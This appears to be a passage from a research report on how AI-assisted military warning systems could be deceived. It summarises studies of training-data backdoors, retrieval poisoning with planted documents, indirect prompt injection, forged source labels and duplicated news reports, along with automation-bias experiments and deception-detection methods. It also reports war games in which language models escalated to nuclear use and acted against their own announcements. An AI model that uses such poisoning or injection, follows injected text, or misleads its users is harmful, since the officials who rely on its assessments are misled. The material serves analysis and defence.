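Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Because larger models train on more text, poisoning them would then require an impractical number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase.

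Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. To test whether this had created a backdoor, the researchers measured how much less predictable a model's output became after the trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text for a 13-billion-parameter model.

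The pattern also held for other behaviours. One model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another test, the researchers poisoned the examples used to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so that it would comply when a request contained the trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally, so a routine test would probably miss the backdoor. American policy leaves little time for a longer search. The Pentagon's AI strategy requires adoption of new frontier models within 30 days of release, according to War on the Rocks.

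ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes the finding as applying to a model of any size, but the experiment only tested models up to 13 billion parameters, and today's leading models are probably much larger. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive realistic post-training. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

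Gibberish would be useless to a deceiver because it would alert Westmark that something was wrong. A deceiver needs the model to produce a plausible but wrong estimate, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned documents. Developers also collect training data well before anyone uses the model, so a third state could not use poisoning to exploit a sudden quarrel over an island. A state planning its own attack a year ahead would have more time, so this kind of poisoning is better suited to masking.

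A model that keeps learning from the news would shorten the delay. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) simulated one by giving a small model 30 days of reports containing 500 true claims and 171 lies. In one version, each lie appeared in an original report and ten copies. When the model learned from every report, it absorbed 86 per cent of the lies about invented people. When it learned each claim only once, it still absorbed 83 per cent, so the copies made little difference once a lie had got in.

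Repetition mattered more when a second model filtered the claims. With Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, as the filter, 41 per cent of the accepted claims were false, compared with 25 per cent without a filter. It accepted 56 per cent of the copied lies but only 28 per cent of the true claims, many of which had appeared in just one report. Genuine early warnings also often come from a single source, so such a filter could remove them while letting a well-publicised fake through.

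### Planted documents

Planting a document in a retrieval store avoids the delay of training, because the model may read it the same day. Most retrieval software converts the question Q and each text T into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculates a similarity score:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), f(T))

Here f is the program that produces the list of numbers. Some systems use one program for questions and another for texts. The software passes the few highest-scoring texts to the language model, so a planted text has to score high enough to be among them and then lead the model to the false answer.

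Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, were the first to build an attack around these two conditions. They added five false texts per question to a store of about 2.7 million genuine ones, without being able to read the store or query the language model. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the system gave their chosen answer 97 per cent of the time. The models tested, such as GPT-4, are now old, but the attack exploits how retrieval selects texts as well as the weaknesses of a particular model. A later attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) needed only one planted text per question and outperformed earlier methods.

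These success rates may overstate how well the attacks would work against a store that holds many genuine documents on the same subject. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and 7 defences. The attacks worked well on the standard question sets but much less well on expanded versions, though more elaborate retrieval systems remained susceptible. The drop probably occurred because more genuine texts competed for the few places in the model's input. Westmark's archive might therefore give good protection against false documents about the history of Eastmark's army, but very little against false reports of what happened at the river last night.

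In all these attacks, the attacker chooses the question in advance. This seriously limits attacks on a general-purpose chatbot, since its users could ask anything. It matters less for attacks on a warning system, whose users are bound to ask whether Eastmark is about to cross the river. But those users want a probability based on many reports, whereas Zou and colleagues tested questions with one short answer, such as the name of a company's chief executive.

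Newer systems search repeatedly, compare what they find and write a long report, which is closer to an analyst's work. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested such systems with 5,933 misleading documents. Planting a single document raised the share of reports that adopted its false conclusion from zero to 54.7 per cent on average. Other models had consistently classified the same documents as misleading when asked to check them. Being able to recognise a misleading document therefore did not ensure that a system would reject it while writing a report. The researchers had refined and selected the documents, so an ordinary false story would probably succeed less often.

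*The Synthetic Web* (2026) found a similar result on an artificial internet. Placing one plausible false article at the top of the search results caused accuracy to collapse in six leading models, even though they had unrestricted access to true articles. The models did little extra searching, and their stated confidence matched their accuracy poorly. This is worrying for a warning system because a minister may treat the model's confidence as a reason not to wait for the drone.

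Propagandists already seem to be trying to corrupt language models outside the laboratory. ExecutiveGov cites a study of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social-media accounts. The study described a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian disinformation. Follow-up research found popular chatbots citing websites linked to the network. These citations show that the material reached the chatbots, but they don't show that it changed the answers. None of this concerned a warning of attack.

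A planted document can be both timely and specific, because its writer can name tomorrow's date. The experiments provide much less evidence about consistency with classified sources. In *The Synthetic Web*, the models had access to true articles that contradicted the lie but failed to use them. But an intelligence service could instruct its software to check every alarming claim against intercepts and satellite images, and no public experiment has measured how that precaution would affect a planted warning.

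### Text mistaken for an instruction

A language model receives its user's request and the retrieved documents as one sequence of text. Developers train models to prioritize the user's request, but a model may still follow an instruction hidden in a document. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. ExecutiveGov describes one experiment in which hidden instructions caused ChatGPT to leak personal data from a Google Drive account, and another in which they let researchers take control of a smart-home system.

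Zou and colleagues considered injected instructions less suitable than false statements for attacking a retrieval system. The search still has to retrieve the hidden instruction before the model can read it, and earlier studies had detected injected instructions with few mistakes. Those studies are now at least two years old, and both attackers and defenders have had time to improve.

Unlike a false report, prompt injection does not need a convincing story. A false report adds one item to the evidence about whether an attack is imminent, and classified sources may contradict that item. An injected instruction that the model follows can change how it treats all the evidence, so those sources might not help. Injection could work equally well for hiding a real attack or for making one seem imminent.

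Warning systems are unusually exposed to prompt injection because they deliberately collect documents written by an adversary. But an analyst who opens the original document may find the injected instruction, which the adversary would find much harder to explain as an honest mistake than a false news story. The published experiments mostly made a model leak information or carry out an action, and do not show how often an injection could move the estimated probability of an attack from 30 to 70 per cent without anyone noticing.

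### Forged labels and conflicting accounts

When two reports disagree, a model has to decide which to follow, and the names attached to them affect its choice. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 freely downloadable models 7,440 pairs of conflicting statements about fictional people, places and events. The models had to choose between the two. The researchers first recorded the probability that a model chose statement A when neither had a source, then added invented sources and measured the change:

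source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

Overall, the models gave the most weight to government agencies, then to newspapers, then to private individuals and social-media users. Although that order seems reasonable, the researchers had invented every source and simply typed in its name. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a claimed source changed the weight a model gave to a message even when nothing authenticated the claim. A model might therefore give more weight to a forged order cancelling leave just because of its letterhead.

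When a less credible source repeated its claim, the models could favour that claim over one from a more credible source. Schuster and colleagues reduced this effect by up to 79 per cent with additional training, while keeping at least 72.5 per cent of the original source preferences. Most of the 13 models rarely declined to answer when they had that option, even though the statements gave them no good way to decide. When the statements had no sources, one version of Alibaba's Qwen model assigned an average probability of 59 per cent to "can't be answered", but several others assigned less than 3 per cent.

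*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that, among equally frequent errors, models more often adopted those that fit what they already treated as plausible. This resembles Magruder's principle, that it is easier to maintain an opponent's belief than to change it. A model whose training data described Eastmark as aggressive might need less false evidence to conclude that Eastmark's two brigades were about to cross. An ordinary test that feeds in random errors would miss this weakness, because a deceiver does not choose errors at random.

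### Ten reports from one planted story

Suppose a third state plants a story on a local news site that Eastmark has cancelled all leave at the river. Nine other outlets pick it up, and Westmark's software collects all ten reports. Each report is weak evidence of an attack, with an assumed likelihood ratio of 1.5. Westmark again starts with an estimated 5 per cent chance of attack and has a threshold of 60 per cent.

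If the software treats the ten reports as independent, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times, for a combined ratio of 57.7. The estimate crosses the threshold at the ninth report and reaches 75 per cent at the tenth. If the software counts the story once, the estimate rises only to 7 per cent. An attacker can cause this difference without having to fake what a satellite observes or forge a secret document.

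Real reports often fall somewhere between these two cases. Ten journalists might all start from the planted story, but some might also telephone a soldier's family. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for the number of independent sources that k related ones are worth:

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The correlation ρ measures how strongly the sources' errors are related, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The formula assumes normally distributed errors, so it is only a rough guide to news reports. If ρ is 0.5, ten reports provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand would provide slightly less than two.

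| How Westmark counts the ten reports | Worth in independent reports | Estimated chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 10 | 75% |
| Slightly related (ρ = 0.1) | 5.3 | 31% |
| Closely related (ρ = 0.5) | 1.8 | 10% |
| Copies of one story | 1 | 7% |
| Copies of a story known to be planted | 0 | 5% |

The last row assumes that the third state would have planted the story whether or not Eastmark meant to attack, so the story is not evidence of an attack.

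Copying on this scale is common. Metales and colleagues examined 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9 per cent had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. They also found 835 groups of near-copies that each included at least six outlets. An opponent might therefore need to plant only one story for other outlets to copy. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) adds that when designers decide how to split, merge or pass on documents, they also choose how to count evidence, even if they don't realise it.

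Language models do not apply either calculation consistently. Metales and colleagues showed four models 80 lies about invented people, supported by reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of lies each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three reports in different words | Three copies labelled as one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
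| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

For the two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, three copies of a report were far more persuasive than one. Adding a note that all three came from the same agency story made no significant difference. Ten copies were less persuasive than three, and the researchers could not fully explain why. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every lie after one report, so removing copies would do little to protect it.

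Gemini 2.5 Pro responded strongly to the note, but it also rejected every true claim that carried one. It treated "one source" as a sign of falsehood, when it should have given the copies the weight of a single report. That error would help a masker, because a true warning can come from a single source, as when Louis Lochner's informant in Berlin gave him the correct date for the German invasion.

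Changing the wording made three reports more persuasive to Gemini 2.5 Pro, although different wording does not show that journalists worked independently. The researchers' text-matching copy detector linked 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the copies that a language model had reworded. This is a problem for any defence that relies on tracing sources. Two outlets that coordinate a lie without copying each other are even harder to catch, and Metales and colleagues do not solve that problem.

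Their four models were small or about a year old. Shao and colleagues tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on an abstract version of the problem. Two sources each issued three reports about a hidden fact, and each report had a 65 per cent chance of being right. The prompt gave the models the reports' reliability and how closely reports from the same source were related, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability for every case.

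Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 3 independent reports when their errors were unrelated, 1.7 when the errors had a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 at 0.6, and 1 when the reports were perfect copies. The researchers then told the models to count only the first report from each source. Opus and Sol followed this rule in all 744 cases with unrelated errors, and their answers got worse because the rule made them discard good evidence. Their root-mean-square error, measured against the correct probability, was about 21 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, also did worse with the instruction when errors were unrelated, but did better when the reports were copies.

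Westmark therefore cannot solve the problem by setting its software to count every source once. If ten soldiers' families independently complain about cancelled leave and the software merges their posts, the estimate stays at 7 per cent when it should be 75. The software needs information about how the reports are related, which Shao and colleagues supplied but a deceiver would try to hide.

### Mixing open and secret data

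Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that military AI becomes more exposed as it takes in more data. Armed forces control their own sensors and agents, but decision-support systems usually work better with more information, so armed forces are under pressure to add commercial and public material that anyone can manipulate. Their example is the near-boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026, where the system had access to intercepted signals and open sources.

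The opposing argument is that secret intelligence can expose a planted story. A third state can fill the news with reports of cancelled leave, but it may not know that Westmark reads the messages Eastmark would have to send before crossing the river. Suppose Westmark would see such messages before 80 per cent of attacks and in 5 per cent of quiet weeks. Seeing none then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21. Even if the software has wrongly counted the planted story ten times and reached an estimate of 75 per cent, the lack of messages lowers it to 39 per cent, well below the threshold for air strikes.

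This protection depends on the software treating missing messages as evidence. Retrieval finds documents that resemble the question, and usually nobody writes a document about an order Eastmark never gave. A language model with ten alarming articles and no intercepts in its input may just summarise the articles. Somebody has to tell it which messages Westmark would expect to see, whether the collection system was working, and that nothing arrived.

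Secret data can also mislead if the deceiver has influenced it. If the forged order from the river story triggers the intercept source, the same calculation raises the estimate from 75 to 98 per cent. A secret report may also repeat the public story it seems to confirm, as when the KGB's London station sent newspaper stories to Moscow.

An intruder might instead alter the secret records. Frank Bradley, who commands US special operations forces, has said that a key challenge is protecting intelligence databases from hostile AI agents that could change information unnoticed, according to *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити*, РБК-Україна's Ukrainian summary of a Defense One report. He was describing a future threat, and it would require far more access than placing a story on a news site.

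Bresnick and Probasco's argument is strongest when a system puts everything into one store and lets the model decide what to combine. If Westmark instead keeps the secret material separate and uses it to test claims from open sources, the reply to their argument is at its strongest. No published experiment has compared the two designs using the same planted warning, so it is unknown how much separation helps. A service with good intercepts would probably gain from checking public reports against them, while a smaller state that relies mainly on public reports would have little to check them against.

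## Experiments on how people and models act on a warning

A corrupted assessment does harm only if somebody acts on it. People nearly acted on one in 2026, after a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo, but we can't tell from one incident how often people follow wrong advice from a machine. Experimenters can measure this by deliberately giving volunteers wrong advice. Other researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries and recorded what the models do in a crisis.

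Automation bias can cause two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on a machine's wrong output, which is what a provoker needs. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, which is what a masker needs. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to trust it.

### Wrong advice about aircraft

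Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested errors of commission on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their first answer.

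People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. Random advice would agree with the first answer about half the time, so if people changed only when the advice contradicted them, they gave way in nearly half of the rounds in which it did. Giving way may sometimes have been sensible, because during practice they had got an average of only 2.65 out of 5 right, barely better than guessing.

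People's reliance on AI rose and then fell as their experience with it increased. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one index. After advice from an algorithm, the estimated chance that a person changed their answer was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. The differences are modest, and people with more experience of AI may also differ in other ways.

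### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where enough of the aircraft was visible to check the advice, they estimated that cadets followed wrong advice from an algorithm 8 per cent of the time and civilians 18 per cent. (They also give lower figures of 3.9 and 9 per cent, apparently because those count all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the ones where it was right.)

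Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested rather than still in testing. This difference hardly affected the civilians.

Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were all at one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and answered three years earlier, before many people had used a chatbot. Cadets were also better at the task, with 77 per cent right in practice against 52 per cent for civilians, but the estimates adjust for this.

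Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The participants were cadets, who are future junior officers, sorting pictures for a tiny amount of course credit. Their situation differs from that of a minister deciding on air strikes, who would have more time and more advisers, but also more to lose from ignoring a true warning.

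The study is less informative about algorithm aversion. It reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but the count seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. As a deadly example of aversion, Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification.

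Both experiments gave people false information, and the easier rounds let them check it against the picture, which was always genuine. But if Westmark's minister doubted the software and asked to see the photographs of the wood, they would show pontoons, because the deceiver had put pontoons there. The experiments are therefore a better guide to attacks that make software misread genuine evidence than to attacks that corrupt the evidence itself.

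They also could not measure errors of omission, because people who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. Masking may exploit these errors. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. People may therefore not question the absence of a warning from a system that has correctly reported "no attack" for ten years.

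### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Early war games with language models used much weaker models than today's. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two from 2024, both designed to measure escalation rather than deception. Rivera and colleagues let models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

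In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. It had thirty options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and could not see the rival's choice until both had chosen.

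In every game, at least one side made nuclear signals, such as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Payne counts battlefield nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, and threats of a strategic attack, the kind aimed at cities, in 76 per cent. The table gives the share of its games in which each model reached a given level or higher.

| Model | Nuclear signals | Battlefield nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
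|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The levels form a single scale, so a model that threatened cities without firing anything would also count as having reached battlefield use. The figures in that column may therefore be slightly too high. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it reached that level twice because the game sometimes raised a player's nuclear move by one to three steps to simulate an accident.

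These accidents happened in 86 per cent of games. Only the player who had the accident knew it was one, so the rival saw what looked like a deliberate escalation and had no way to check. The accidents resemble honest errors more than planted indicators, since nobody chose when they happened.

Announcements could mislead too. Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced in just over 70 per cent of turns, and Gemini did so in half. A rival could test an announcement only against past behaviour. In one game, GPT-5.2 had a long record of restraint and of threats it did not carry out, and Gemini cited that record to forecast a conventional attack. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 instead launched several battlefield nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. GPT-5.2 may not have planned to mislead Gemini, but the effect was much like that of the Tahrir exercises on Israel.

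### A report that the rival is about to strike

One of Payne's scenarios closely resembles a planted indicator. The briefing told a player that its intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the opponent was in the final stage of preparing a massive nuclear strike, and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. Both players apparently received this briefing, so each began the game warned of an attack that the other had not chosen to make.

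Players could not check the report. One of the thirty options included reconnaissance flights, but only as military pressure, and choosing it gave players no new intelligence. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by turn 4 of one such game. In another, Claude had no evidence against the report but wrote on turn 4 that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and it chose to de-escalate. Payne did not run the same scenario without the report, so the report's effect on either decision is unknown.

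Jensen and colleagues used a simpler test with many more repetitions. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis, and varied which country was asking for advice. Eight models answered every version five times by choosing from a short list of actions. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nuclear use alone made up less than 2 per cent.

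The models often answered the same question differently from one run to the next. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent of them a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. Models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10 per cent), which may partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

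Some versions added two sentences, one stating that the crisis threatened the state's survival and one raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Together they increased the rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but had no significant effect on the other five models. An opponent who could insert such a claim about survival into a briefing might shift some models' advice without faking any military preparations. However, the two sentences always appeared together, so the survival claim may not have caused the change. The models also had no reason to think the survival claim was false, and the list of actions did not include asking for more information.

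None of these four studies (the two on aircraft, Payne's games and the benchmark) tested planted indicators. A direct test would give several groups of players the same crisis and put a forged order in some groups' files. Players could wait a day for a drone flight that might expose the forgery. Researchers could then measure how often the forgery changed the decision and how often players chose to wait for the drone.

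### Whether earlier warning leaves time to check

RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that faster warning can help but may also shorten the time for testing interpretations. Supporters of AI in warning argue that it gives people longer to think, because software notices preparations sooner. Software can flag unusual movements in seconds, but leaders still need to judge what the other side intends and talk to allies. Meanwhile, they may feel pressure to take visible precautions, and the rival then reacts to those, as Israel did to Egypt's mobilisation in 1967.

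Which argument is right depends on what sets the deadline. Suppose Westmark expects Eastmark to cross the river at dawn on Thursday, so any air strikes have to begin by midnight on Wednesday. An older system would raise the alarm at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, which leaves 30 hours. A faster one would raise it at 6 a.m. on Monday, which leaves 66. The warning rests on a fake, and every six hours of checking has a 20 per cent chance of exposing it. (These numbers are invented too.)

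If the minister uses all the available time, the fake has a 33 per cent chance of going undetected with the older system and a 9 per cent chance with the faster one. But if Westmark's procedures require a decision within six hours of any alarm, the fake goes undetected 80 per cent of the time with either system, and the faster one only means that any mistake happens on Monday instead of Tuesday.

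Acting early also means acting before the expensive late-stage preparations for an attack, which are the hardest to fake. A minister who decides on Monday may be relying on a forged order and some radio traffic. By waiting until Wednesday, the minister would have learned whether Eastmark was really moving ammunition.

Experience with targeting suggests that armed forces may not use the time they save for checking. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in an American corps used the Maven Smart System to match the work of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. Much of the saved time seems to have gone into more strikes, and the smaller staff left fewer people who might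 notice something odd. A government that wants earlier warning to give it more time for checking probably has to write that time into its procedures.

RSIS suggests separating internal alerts from visible movements so that a government can prepare without alarming its rival while it checks the warning. It cites a false Soviet missile alarm in 1983 and a Norwegian rocket that worried Russia in 1995. In both cases, people paused to reassess a launch warning despite having very little time. Having days of warning should make pausing easier, unless a recommendation on the screen makes waiting look negligent.

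The experiments do not settle how much a deadline matters. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically peaked at moving nuclear weapons forward, and it won none. With a deadline, it typically peaked between threatening cities and giving a final warning before a strategic strike, and it won six of eight games. But the deadlines came with different stories, including the one about an imminent nuclear strike, so the stories may have caused part of the change. Horowitz and Kahn found that people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds, but both the quality of the picture and the time limit varied in those rounds.

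### Whether war games predict real decisions

A common objection to all these games is that nothing is at stake and the rules may reward behaviour that real leaders avoid. In Payne's game, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference, which may help explain why no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Real leaders also have allies to keep and a fear of nuclear war that a model may lack. They have rarely started wars because they feared an imminent attack.

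Payne accepts that the scenarios are artificial and points out that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He argues that games are useful for exploring how crises can develop, provided researchers compare the models' behaviour with people's. He also rejects the idea that the Cold War setting determined the results, because each model played both sides and the three still behaved very differently. Those differences show that the setting did not determine everything, but any of the models might still act differently when advising a real government than it did in the games.

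The objection is weaker for models than for people. A human player knows the war is imaginary, while a model advising a ministry would receive text much as it does in a game. However, a model may recognise a test, and a ministry's system would have its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system instead of assuming it will behave like the basic model.

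Their study and Payne's both used GPT-5.2 but got very different results, which shows how much the set-up matters. In the benchmark, the model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, while in Payne's games it reached that level 64 per cent of the time. A game contains many decisions, which explains part of the gap, but a constant 2 per cent chance per turn would lead to nuclear use in only about 27 per cent of games of average length. Neither figure can be used as an estimate for a warning system in service. The games are more useful as evidence of what can go wrong. For example, a model may look restrained until somebody gives it a deadline, and a ministry that tested its software only in calm conditions would miss that.

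## Trials of methods for detecting deception

A warning system would be much harder to deceive if a person or program could recognise a fake before the government acted on it. About twenty years ago, the United States built software meant to do this and tested it against people trying to fool it.

### RAID and the nine feints

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) programme from 2004 to 2008. It dealt with infantry battles in cities that last a couple of hours, a very different task from judging whether a state will attack next week. One part of the software predicted the enemy's movements, and a separate deception module looked for feints, decoys and hidden fighters.

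*Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) describes three ways software can look for deception. It can work out which explanation of the evidence would help the enemy most if the friendly side believed it. It can identify the preparations that each enemy plan depends on, since the enemy has most reason to hide or fake those. It can also compare its earlier predictions with current observations and flag any difference it can't explain. RAID's deception module also weighed the drawbacks of a deception for the enemy against what the enemy would gain if it worked.

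That reasoning can fail when a third party is involved. In the river story, Eastmark gains nothing if Westmark bombs its airfields. A module that considered only Eastmark's interests would find no reason for Eastmark to fake an attack, so it might classify the forged order as genuine.

*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports two experiments from 2005. A commander fought simulated battles against five experienced wargamers playing insurgents. He fought each battle twice, several days apart, once with advice from the RAID software and once with a staff of four. The insurgents attempted nine feints. RAID identified four and the staff three.

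The difference between the software's and the staff's detection rates is not statistically significant, as Ownby and Kott acknowledge. If both faced all nine feints, which Ownby and Kott don't make clear, the software's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 79 per cent, and the staff's from 7 to 70. They also don't report how often either mistook a genuine movement for a feint, which matters because a program that called every movement a feint would have caught all nine.

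The battles were unusual too, because both sides could see where every fighter was. The insurgents could mislead the commander about where they were going but could not hide any of their fighters.

Later games removed this advantage by revealing only 20 to 25 per cent of the opposing force to each side. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, measured how well RAID and the staff located the rest. They drew circles around all the estimated positions and widened them until half of the real positions fell inside. RAID needed a radius of 50 metres or less in 33.9 per cent of its estimates, compared with 9.6 per cent for the staff. These results are good evidence that RAID could find concealed fighters, but they don't show that it could recognise a feint.

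Kott and Milks also explain why a detection rate means little by itself. It depends on the skill of the deceiver, so a system that beats a clumsy opponent may fail against a good one. They prefer to give the software and a human staff the same information and test whether:

P(|S − S′| < |S − S″|) > θ

The software's estimate (S′) must have at least a probability θ of being closer to the real situation (S) than the staff's estimate (S″). The argument assumes that a better deceiver would mislead both about equally. That is reasonable for an ambush but not for an adversarial example, which fools only the software. The insurgent players in these games did not know whether they faced software or a staff, and afterwards said they had been unable to tell. They therefore could not design tricks specifically for the software, as an opponent of a modern warning system would.

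### Making deception one of the hypotheses

A person can apply similar reasoning on paper. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, argued that analysts ask whether evidence supports the explanation they already favour, and overlook that it may fit several others equally well. Heuer, who had worked for the CIA, later developed a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and judges each item against every explanation. The analyst then checks whether the conclusion depends on just a few items, and finally lists future events that would show the conclusion was wrong.

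Deception belongs in that table as a hypothesis even when there is no evidence of it. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter on the method, warns against ruling it out for lack of evidence, since a good deception would leave none.

Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, thought the basic method could make analysts easier to deceive. It encourages them to estimate how likely an explanation is given the evidence, when they should estimate how likely the evidence is under each explanation. In their example, sensors detect krypton gas in a country suspected of enriching uranium. (Krypton is a better sign of reprocessing spent fuel, but the logic is the same.) Engineers also use krypton to find leaks in pipelines, so if the country has many pipelines, the gas would probably be present even without enrichment. A government that wanted to frighten its neighbours could also release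 some on purpose.

Their version adds deception to the list of explanations and scores each item of evidence by its likelihood ratio. The table applies this method to the river example, with invented numbers. Each figure is the chance of seeing the evidence if the explanation at the top of the column is true.

| Evidence | Eastmark is about to attack | Eastmark is only showing resolve | Somebody is faking an attack |
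|---|---|---|---|
| Order cancelling leave | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Radio traffic of a corps headquarters | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Pontoons in the wood | 80% | 5% | 70% |
| No ammunition trains seen | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| *Starting estimate* | *5%* | *93%* | *2%* |
| *After the first three items* | *74%* | *1%* | *26%* |
| *After all four* | *24%* | *2%* | *75%* |

The first three items hardly help to separate a real attack from a fake one, because a competent faker supplies them too. The trains are nine times as likely to be missing if the attack is fake, so their absence lowers the estimated chance of a real attack from 74 to 24 per cent. If Westmark had left out the third column, the same four items would have put the chance of attack at 93 per cent, above its 60 per cent threshold for air strikes.

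The final estimate depends heavily on two of the guesses. If Westmark had put the initial chance of fakery at 0.1 per cent instead of 2, the estimate would be 81 per cent and Westmark would strike. The 10 per cent for the missing trains also assumes that Eastmark cannot hide them, so their absence protects Westmark against provocation only as far as it can trust its own cameras. If masking gave a real attacker an even chance of keeping its trains out of sight, the estimate would be 61 per cent.

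McNaught (2011) found in *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework* that Bayesian networks, programs that calculate how linked events change one another's probabilities, performed better when they included missing evidence.

### The method applied to Midway

Stech and Elsässer tested their version on the Battle of Midway in June 1942. Japan planned to seize Midway Island and destroy the American fleet when it came to defend the island. The Americans had broken Japanese codes and were waiting nearby, while false radio traffic made their carriers appear to be in the South Pacific. Stech and Elsässer started with a 9 per cent probability of an ambush and updated it with what Japan knew. The estimate rose to 70 per cent in May and 98 per cent by 3 June, the day before the battle.

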